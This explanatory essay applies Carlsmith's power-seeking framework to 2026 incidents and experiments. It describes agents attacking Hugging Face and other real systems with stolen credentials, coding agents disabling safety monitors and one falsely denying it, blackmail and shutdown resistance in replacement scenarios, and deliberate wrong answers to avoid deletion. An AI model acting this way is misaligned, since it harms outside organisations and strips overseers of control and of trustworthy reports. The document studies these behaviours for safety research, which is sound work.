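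Carlsmith says this is at least somewhat complicated, since people may be able to keep any single AI from reaching that position. He also thinks the weaker AIs matter even if the reply is correct, because they could help people prepare for the stronger ones by working on alignment research, security and methods of control, and perhaps by helping people coordinate. Whether they help depends on their incentives, which are still affected by the path to power and the risk of failure.

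Suppose two generations of AI have the same attitudes. Each values the payout at 100, its best alternative at 60 and failure at 0, and dislikes the path by 10, so each will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 67%. The older AI has a 40% chance, so it keeps working. The newer one would have a 90% chance against today's defences and would make the attempt, but it won't if the older AI's security work brings that chance down to 50%. The older AI can therefore prevent the takeover without either AI having better goals, provided it does its work properly.

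An AI with no reason to rebel may still do a poor job. Carlsmith treats this as a separate and usually less serious problem, because people can often correct bad work but may not be able to recover an AI that has escaped. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* was much more pessimistic about relying on such an AI to help develop its successors. In the commenter's view, the AI would have to expect to gain more from people's gratitude afterwards than from its chance of a takeover. People would also need a way to check work they might not understand, and the commenter was not optimistic about any existing proposal for doing so.

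The older AI might also sabotage the defences so that a later AI could take over. Carlsmith counts this as coordination between AIs, even if the later one doesn't exist yet. The older AI would benefit only if its successor shared its goals or returned the favour, and by then the older AI might have no way to make it do so.

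## Reading real incidents for the power sought and the path taken

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several accounts of their AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems or weakening software meant to monitor AI behaviour. In his comparison, Carlsmith reasons from what an AI wants and believes to what it will do. Anyone trying to explain a real incident has to do the reverse and infer the AI's wants and beliefs from its actions.

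### Four questions to ask

Suppose an employee logs in with a colleague's password to finish a report due that evening. We can ask four questions about what happened.

1. What access or control did she gain? She could open her colleague's files.
2. What did she do to get it? She used a password that wasn't hers.
3. What did she want it for? She needed some figures for the report.
4. What would she have had otherwise? She would have handed in the report late.

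The first and third questions are about what could be gained, the second is about the path, and the fourth is about the best non-rogue option. The answers should describe what the person or AI expected at the time, because the decision depended on those expectations. An activity log mostly shows what happened, which may be quite different from what they expected.

The same answers can fit several explanations, and more than one can be true at once. She may have decided that the report mattered more than the rule about passwords, in which case she sought access as a means to a task. She may have been so intent on finishing that she hardly considered the rule, which would be reckless persistence. Or she may have mistakenly thought her colleague had given permission.

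To tell these explanations apart, we would change one thing and see if she did it again. If a later deadline would have stopped her, she was weighing the access against her alternative. If a note from her colleague saying "please don't" would have stopped her, she had probably misunderstood. If she would have carried on after reading the note, a misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. Nobody can rerun the evening with a person, but developers can sometimes rerun an AI model from a chosen point in an incident.

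### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit one particular flaw in a practice program to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI called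 highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents gained a great deal of access, running their own code on Hugging Face's servers and reaching private databases and repositories. They used other people's credentials to do this, and some gave harmful changes innocent-looking descriptions.

They seem to have wanted all this mainly to find out how OpenAI would score them. The investigators used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. An agent could have several motives, and 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 21 showed an interest in helping other agents or the group.

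Many of the agents expected to fail otherwise. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. They soon worked out what their flags must be without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the flags the wrong way.

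They were mistaken, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, which would still have been cheating, but without attacking Hugging Face. The agents were comparing the attack with an alternative they thought was much worse than it was.

This belief also left some of them with little to lose. On another of the board's projects, one agent considered ending its run early so the others could learn something about the scorer. It expected to be disqualified anyway, and reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". An AI in that position has a success threshold close to zero.

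The agents' stated reasons mostly support the view that they sought access as a means to a task. The 66 that wanted infrastructure or credentials look like an example of instrumental convergence, since agents with different tasks wanted the same generally useful things. But nearly all of them wanted to pass the same kind of test, so we can learn little from the incident about what agents with unrelated goals would do.

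The agents misjudged the scoring, but most don't seem to have thought they had permission for the attack. METR found that they often recognised it as outside their task, and found no case in which an agent concluded that it was an intended part of it. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which the agent that proposed it then dropped. These apparent inhibitions rarely changed much. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

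The agents also showed signs of reckless persistence. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful. Others may have been following orders, since agents on the board gave one another assignments. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. The investigators didn't have the scope to examine whether this explained the agents' behaviour.

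The most informative test would have been to tell the agents how the scoring worked, or give them a solvable task, and see whether they still attacked. The investigators couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They also didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and they had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

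It is also unclear whether the agents would have left once they had what they were looking for. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to its task, but its record ends soon afterwards. Many other agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something external ended their runs.

The investigation covered only part of what happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents got into other outside systems, and that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

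### Claude models in tests that were connected to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Each model was looking for a flag in a cybersecurity exercise. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. They hadn't said which systems it was allowed to attack.

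| Model | Access it gained | What it did | Its situation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's live database | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them | It was still looking for a way to get the flag |
| Internal research model | An unrelated organisation's system and files | Broke in, downloaded files and installed a remote-control program | Its assigned target had shut down automatically |
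| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's user records | Downloaded and changed records, and deleted a user's account | It had spent most of the session failing to find the flag |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Administrator control of an outside machine | Collected passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information | It had accidentally broken its target and couldn't end the task |

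Mythos 5's run shows how one instrumental goal can lead to another. The model decided to publish a package to get the flag. Publishing required an account, and at one point the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that would help it register one. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had misjudged the situation. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, described three of the incidents, which the company then thought were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was simulated. By September, Anthropic had decided that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

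Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after about 1% of its actions. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but tended to explain it away while working on the task.

The researchers then reran the model from the point just before it committed to publishing the package. When they added more signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went on acting outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. If it had done so only because of an honest mistake, correcting the mistake should have made it stop more often.

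Only an unambiguous statement that Mythos 5 had reached a live system on the public internet clearly changed its behavior. It then never went ahead with the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish one. This suggests that it had some inhibition against attacking real systems, but could avoid applying it as long as it had any room to doubt that the system was real.

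Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company it was attacking was real, but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old, the model still interacted with the company's site in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those interactions involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

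Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission. But it was still reckless, because it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

When Mythos 5 was reminded to stay within the scope of its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The timing shouldn't matter to an AI that was carefully weighing what it could gain against how it would get it. The result fits better with a model that gets absorbed in what it is already doing. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

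OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how models that work for a long time can solve harder problems, but their persistence gives them more opportunities to do things nobody wants. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them aligned.

The research model provides the best evidence on the fourth question, whether a better alternative would have stopped the models. In the original run, it eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. That may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. But when the researchers changed the instructions to let it end the task without a penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

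In the formula, this raised N, the value of the best non-rogue option, without changing the payout or the path. The new instructions may also have worked by telling the model that giving up was acceptable. The early version of Opus 4.6 seems to have sought the same way out, since it tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. These attempts make it seem unlikely that it was eager to control someone else's machine, though it did gain that control and showed little concern about whose machine it was.

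Anthropic's reruns can separate these explanations much better than METR could in the Hugging Face case, but they have limits. Most started partway through an incident, so the models may have been continuing bad behaviour they had already been shown. Other AI models graded the results, and Anthropic has not yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

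### Agents that weakened safety monitoring

The agents in OpenAI's October report were doing routine programming inside the company, not trying to break into anything, when they weakened software that monitors for AI misbehaviour. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two cases.

In the first incident, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build tests from feedback in the workplace chat app Slack, and told it not to post any messages there while searching. When the monitoring software stalled, the agent first decided that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts turned off. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received alerts about them. The agent told the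 researcher only that it had sent no messages.

The second case came to light three days later. A user had asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of another project's code without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had told the first agent never to disable the monitor. When the first agent passed the work to a subordinate agent, it weakened that instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate", and both then took this as permission to remove the monitor. When the user later asked whether the monitor was gone, the first agent falsely said it hadn't removed it.

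In both cases the agents gained freedom from oversight, but it isn't entirely clear whether they gained it for themselves or for other programs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the Astra agent removed its own monitor. In ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the monitor appears to belong to the program that the agent was moving. The difference matters because an agent gains more by escaping supervision than by leaving another program unmonitored. OpenAI also found several cases in which agents launched new software without monitoring, but Zorz reports that the agents themselves were still monitored in those cases.

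The agents were apparently trying to follow an instruction as literally as possible, either by sending no messages or by matching the code they were copying. If they had followed it less literally, they would have finished the job with a few safety alerts sent, or with code that differed slightly from the original.

OpenAI is considering two explanations. The agents may not have understood why monitoring mattered, or they may have a particular tendency to evade it. ABC News reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

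The details give some support to both readings. Each agent had an instruction it could misread, which suggests overzealous obedience. But the Sol agent had read its instruction correctly before it changed its mind, and the Astra agent had an explicit rule to keep the monitor. The false denial is serious in itself, but it came after the agent had removed the monitor, so it doesn't show why the agent did so. The agent may have been hiding what it had done, or it may have answered carelessly about work it had partly delegated.

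OpenAI plans to test models on pairs of similar tasks, rerun the agents from the same points, and examine the models' internal activity. In one useful pair, the agent would get the same instruction to copy some code, but the original would lack a safety monitor in one version and an ordinary error log in the other. An agent that removed the monitor and the log equally often would probably be copying too literally. Removing the monitor more often would be evidence that the agent did so to avoid oversight.

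### Small payouts and serious paths

In all these incidents, the agents stood to gain little compared with what they did to get it. Hundreds of the Hugging Face agents attacked a company to pass a test. The Astra agent removed a safety system to make its code match an example, then gave a false answer about it. Judging these incidents by what the AI stood to gain would greatly understate how serious they all were.

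We can also learn more about an AI's inhibitions when it misbehaves for a small gain than for a large one. Suppose an agent values finishing a job with the monitor in place at 60 and removing the monitor to finish with a perfect copy at 61. Even if it is certain to succeed, a dislike of removing monitors worth more than 1 should stop it. If it removes the monitor anyway, it either has almost no such dislike or doesn't think the dislike applies. An agent that thinks it will otherwise fail completely might instead be choosing between 0 and 60, and that gain could outweigh a fairly strong inhibition. The monitoring incidents did much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they may be stronger evidence that an inhibition was missing.

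None of the explanations requires the agents to have wanted lasting control over anything. An agent that needs a password to finish a task has a reason to take it even if it will never use it again. Carlsmith's precondition about time still applies, but these runs met it because they lasted many hours or even days, long enough to get the access and use it. Some agents on the message board were willing to end their own runs to help the others, the opposite of what we would expect if each were trying to preserve itself.

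The group did have aims that outlasted its members. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with more time left, and that successor then directed hundreds of others. The agents also built up shared tools and access, and small gains like these can be stages of a larger path. But the shared aim METR describes was still to get passing scores. The investigators found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks and only rarely about hiding from people, though they warn that their search could have missed clearer examples.

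We would learn more about whether an agent seeks lasting control by seeing what it does with its access when it no longer needs it. An agent that only wanted a flag should have no reason to stay in someone else's system after submitting one, so trying to keep its access would suggest that it wanted control. The published accounts of the break-ins don't describe any agent that reached this point. Mythos 5 ran out of time, Opus 4.7 lost its access, the early version of Opus 4.6 used up its computing allowance, and most of the Hugging Face agents stopped before finding a way to fool the scorer.

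## Testing whether AI systems respond to the gain or the path

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks they couldn't finish, a false belief about how OpenAI would score them, and hundreds of peers doing the same thing. In a laboratory, researchers can change one of these conditions and keep the others the same.

### An experiment that would separate them

Suppose an agent has to analyse a large dataset by the next morning. The computers assigned to it are enough for a decent analysis. It has also come across a password for another team's cluster, and could do a better analysis by logging in.

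Researchers could first vary the size of the gain. The cluster might have ten spare processors in one version and a thousand in another, while the password, the rules and the chance that someone notices stay the same. Researchers could also vary how long the access lasts, because an agent whose only goal is to finish the analysis has no use for a year of access.

They could then keep the cluster the same and change the path. For example, they could make an administrator more likely to notice the login, make the login destroy another team's work, or add a notice forbidding it. In every version, the agent could still do a decent analysis on its own computers. Without that option, the agent might log in only because it had no other way to do its job.

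| What the researchers change | What it suggests if the agent logs in less often |
|---|---|
| The cluster offers less power | Ambition was part of the reason for logging in |
| Someone is more likely to notice and stop the agent | The agent takes its chance of success into account |
| Getting caught has worse consequences | The agent is averse to failure |
| The login harms another team, or a rule forbids it | The agent has an inhibition against that harm or against breaking the rule |
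| The agent can get more computers by asking | Satisfaction with the honest option matters |

An agent may avoid a harmful act only because it expects punishment. To rule this out, researchers would repeat the harmful version of the test with no chance of detection. If the agent still didn't log in, expecting punishment couldn't be the reason.

A change that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent values its honest option at 60 and failure at 0, and has no inhibitions. With a 95% chance of success, it will log in whether the payout is worth 100 or 80, because the expected values, 95 and 76, are both more than 60. With a 70% chance, the same cut in the payout lowers the expected value from 70 to 56, so the agent chooses the honest option. Researchers who tested only the first case might wrongly conclude that the payout didn't matter. To avoid this mistake, they would need to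 test several levels of each condition.

None of the experiments below makes all these changes. Most worsen the outcome the AI gets if it behaves well, and few offer it more power.

### Threats of replacement

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the emails showed a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

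Anthropic varied whether the AI faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. According to *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the threat of replacement alone was enough to produce misaligned actions, and a conflict of goals was enough to make models leak confidential documents.

Both changes lower N, the value of the best non-rogue option. An AI facing shutdown can no longer keep running by behaving well, and successful blackmail only gets it what it would have had without the threat of shutdown. An AI whose company is about to abandon its goal can expect less progress towards that goal if it does nothing. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to a loss more than to a chance of gain, and it gives little evidence about whether a model that was safe in its job would blackmail someone to get a better one.

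Anthropic also tried adding rules against this kind of behaviour to the model's instructions, which is a change to the path. The rules made blackmail less common but didn't prevent it.

### Resistance to shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

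The researchers had instructed the models to solve the problems, so shutting down meant leaving the task unfinished. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Telling a model not to resist shutdown changes the path, but it also clarifies what the user wants. A model that had misunderstood the request would therefore respond to the new instruction much like one that was inhibited from disobeying. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting once the prompt said that shutdown came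 first.

Thorstad adds that resistance also disappeared in three leading models when the clarified request said the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after learning this. But Zhang, Li and colleagues report that in Palisade's own experiments, models that already sabotaged shutdown did so slightly more often when told they would never run again. Unfinished work seems to explain most of the resistance, but perhaps not all.

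A model may also doubt that a shutdown request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming work, and gave each agent a way to check that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

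In a smaller set of runs without the check, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Some of this suspicion is useful. When the researchers hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them and Fable 5 obeyed one.

Even so, 61% of the failures to comply in the developer sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. Biyani and colleagues point out that all their agents were pursuing goals given in the prompt, so the results don't show how an agent would treat shutdown if training had given it a goal of its own.

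### Making the alternative better or worse

Zhang, Li and colleagues come closest to varying one term at a time. They placed 15 models in conversations where a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report that its dose checks are faulty, knowing that the hospital will then permanently decommission it. In 26% of 6,944 episodes, agents put off, argued against or blocked the step the person needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

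For 12 of the scenarios, the researchers wrote versions that each reduced one source of pressure. The agent's self-preservation prevented the outcome the person wanted 24% of the time in the original versions, and 12% of the time when the agent faced a restricted mode instead of deletion. The agent could still protect itself in the same way, but had less to lose by cooperating. This is fairly direct evidence that satisfaction matters, although the researchers had to rewrite several sentences to make the change.

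The average hides large differences between models. The change reduced blocking by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku's self-preservation was also often mild. In 43% of those cases, it handed the decision back to the person.

A threat had no such effect in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which gave seven models 2,800 Linux administration tasks. The researchers looked for agents that acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required, a definition taken from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark based on text adventure games. In half the tasks, the agent's instructions said that the operators would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

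The automated judge flagged power-seeking in 14 of 700 tasks without a threat and 7 of 700 with a threat. When the instructions also said that someone would review the agent's work for shortcuts, it flagged 15 of 700 in each condition. After correction against human judgments, the rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it kept starting tasks that nobody had given it yet.

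The results likely differ from *SurvAIval* partly because these agents could save themselves by doing better work. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw that its pass rate was 69%, it went back to fix earlier failures. The pharmacy agent had no honest way to avoid being decommissioned.

Two other experiments made the honest option worse without threatening the AI. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, for 1,680 runs in total. One task was to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The agent could reduce its usage or request an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the required approval. Across all seven tasks, agents took a forbidden shortcut like this in 4 of 210 runs when the official route worked and 37 of 210 when it was blocked.

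In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models a normal tool and a risky one that the prompt warned against. Models used the risky tool more often when the normal one had failed permanently than when it would work on a second try. This held in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario. In both experiments, a blocked route also gave the agents more reason to look at the alternatives, so a lower N may not explain the whole effect.

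### Changing the payout

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also compared a useful shortcut with a useless one, and permitted agents to take either. Agents took the useful one in about 8% of runs and the useless one in about 0.5%. This is nearly the payout test described earlier, and it shows that the agents responded to what they could gain. But because both shortcuts were permitted, it doesn't show how much a larger gain would tempt agents to break a rule.

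The same researchers found that agents took forbidden shortcuts no more often when the task was critical. This is weak evidence that the agents ignored the stakes, because the official route was open in both conditions. Making a task more important raises the value of finishing it by either route, so A and N rise together and the agent gains no new reason to cheat. A better test would make the task more important while the official route was blocked or only partly worked.

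*ShutdownMod* contains an accidental test of whether agents respond to the gain. One of its six shutdown messages told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes. This message was no harder to ignore than the others, but the agent had less to gain by continuing. It produced the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three sets of tests. In the developer sessions, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. The messages also differed in other ways, so the smaller gain may not fully explain the result.

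In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features independently across 11 scenarios and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. The four features with the largest effects were giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. The other features, which included a threat to the AI, human review of its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything, had smaller effects.

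A stated goal can change nearly every term of the comparison at once, because it gives the AI a use for power and makes obedience less attractive when it conflicts with that goal. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, though individual models varied a lot. The researchers found no such trend for strategic features in general.

These experiments mostly concern power as a means to completing a task. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a separate test of whether a model wants power as an end, using multiple-choice questions about situations with no obvious task to complete. This removes the task as a motive for choosing power, but a model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

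### Changing the path

When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues permitted the useful shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs, compared with 2% when it was forbidden. The payout was the same in both cases, so the prohibition had some effect. The effect was small mainly because few agents took the shortcut even when it was permitted.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agent always has a workable safe route. The experiment varies the pressure on the agent, whether a summary of its earlier work leaves out what it must not do, and whether an unsafe tool is available. Qi and colleagues report that the missing prohibitions and the unsafe tool had much more effect than the pressure. But an agent that no longer sees a rule may break it out of ignorance, so this isn't a clean test of inhibition.

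*SurvAIval* includes a change that affects the path more directly. In the original scenarios, an agent could avoid deletion by failing to act. In another version, the deletion was already scheduled and the agent had to cancel it. Agents objected more often in this version but prevented the deletion 8 percentage points less often. They may have been more reluctant to interfere than to stall. They may also have sometimes failed to carry out a step they had agreed to, which would have counted as preventing the deletion only in the original version.

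The researchers also varied the person's attitude to harm. Agents blocked the outcome 7 percentage points less often when the person prioritized the people at risk than when the person accepted the danger. This comparison doesn't isolate an inhibition against harm, because only the person's stated priorities changed while the danger stayed the same.

**Detection.** Telling *SurvAIval* agents that an outside reviewer would receive a full log reduced blocking by only 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which one model schemed up to 25 points more often when told that the user would read its spreadsheet later. An AI trying only to avoid detection would have schemed less often, but being told that the user would read the spreadsheet may also have made it seem more important.

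*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant respond to penalties. An environmental regulation required the company to use certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When their instructions contained only the rule, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B obeyed it every time. When they were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini obeyed 34% of the time and Gemma 48%.

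In the earlier formula, a possible fine can only make breaking the rule less attractive. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that stating the fine turned a prohibition into a price. They compare this to a study in which parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine. If so, the fine weakened the inhibition while adding a cost. It's also unclear how much the cost mattered to the AI, since the company would pay it. The experiment raised the chance of an audit and the size of the fine together, so it can't show which of the two a model responded to.

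In the gambling tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, many recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly responded to legal or moral constraints. A model that calculated the same way when it had real opportunities would have little inhibition about taking them.

### Objections to these experiments

The blackmail scenario gave the model a way to stop the shutdown and few good alternatives, so critics can say that it measures how a cornered model behaves, which may have little to do with ordinary use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked this in a follow-up on two Gemini models with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. That fell to 4 of 18 when they could report the problem through an approved procedure, and also to 4 of 18 when they were reminded of the policy. Both changes helped, but neither prevented the shortcut in every run. Models can also accept failure,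 as GPT-5.5 did when it reported the budget shortfall and left the task incomplete.

A model that thinks a scenario is fake has no reason to believe the payout or the victims are real, so its choice reveals little about its ambition or inhibitions. In Anthropic's experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the samples where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. But the samples weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, and whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have made it more willing to blackmail.

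Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In the *SurvAIval* episodes with saved reasoning, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called almost every scenario a probable test, but still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation only reduced the rate of self-preservation from 68% to 60%.

More realistic tests would make the results easier to interpret. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how likely transcripts were to come from evaluations. The shutdown tests built from benchmarks scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on average. Those built from developer sessions scored 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

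A language model may be role-playing a character that fits the story. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments for crimes and kept offending. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, so its behaviour doesn't show that AIs in general are indifferent to punishment.

Researchers can partly answer this objection by giving the AI the same role in two scenarios and changing only who would be affected. In *SurvAIval*, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test 24% of the time when a high score would lead to their deletion, and 5% of the time when the score had no consequences. A general tendency to play a dishonest character wouldn't explain the difference, but the threat of deletion could still have prompted the model to play an AI that tries to survive. In another pair of scenarios,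 agents broke the rules of a cost-cutting exercise to save an ordinary software tool at least as often as to save themselves, so rule-breaking that looks like self-preservation can have another cause. A model that is only playing a role can still do harm if it has access to real tools.

If researchers tell a model to finish a task and then interrupt it, it may resist just because it is obeying the first instruction. This is a good objection to reading Palisade's results as evidence of a general wish to survive, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will resist interruption to complete its task. The experiments support that prediction for a goal given in the prompt. To find out whether it applies more widely, researchers would have to interrupt agents that had no unfinished task, or whose task another agent was certain to complete.

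Järviniemi and colleagues had to revise their scenarios because the first versions usually produced no misbehaviour. They point out that this kind of revision can mislead researchers. If researchers keep rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and the misbehaviour declines when they remove the threat, the decline may only mean that they had tuned the wording to the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and models.

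### What researchers have and haven't tested

| Part of the comparison | What these experiments varied | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Whether a permitted shortcut was useful, and whether an interrupted task still mattered | Small and large amounts of power reached by the same forbidden path, and power that outlasts the task |
| Inhibition | Permission, the wording of rules, and whether the agent had to act or only stall | Different amounts of harm to others, with the same rules and no chance of detection |
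| Chance of success | Whether someone would review the agent's actions, and whether misbehaving would work | Several stated chances of detection, with the penalty held fixed |
| Failure aversion | Fines for the agent's company, which rose along with the chance of an audit | Worse consequences for the AI itself if it is caught, with the chance of detection held fixed |
| Satisfaction | Deletion or restriction, and open or blocked official routes | An honest option that improves in steps while the gain from going rogue stays the same |
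| Payout and path together | Pressure, missing rules and unsafe tools, with a safe route always open | Several payouts combined with several paths in the same scenario, with a good honest option throughout |

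## Reducing the incentive to seize power

In several of these experiments, agents broke rules more often when the honest way of doing a job stopped working. Developers can use this finding because they control much of what an AI can get honestly, as well as its training, tools and monitoring.

Carlsmith divides the possible measures into *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants and objects to, and *option control*, which shapes what it can do and what happens if it does it. He thinks alignment research has concentrated too much on extreme versions of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or containment so good that the AI's motives wouldn't matter. People's good conduct mostly depends on a mixture of the two. Societies limit crime by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and few people would deserve trust if they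 could do anything they liked.

### What each change does to the threshold

The earlier base example shows why a mixture can work. The AI values its best non-rogue option at 60, the payout at 100 and failure at 0, and it has no objection to the steps needed to seize power. It goes rogue if its chance of success is above 60%.

| Change | Success threshold | AI with a 70% chance | AI with a 90% chance |
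|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Goes rogue | Goes rogue |
| Its best non-rogue option rises to 80 | 80% | Cooperates | Goes rogue |
| It dislikes the path by 30 | about 86% | Cooperates | Goes rogue |
| Both of these | out of reach | Cooperates | Cooperates |
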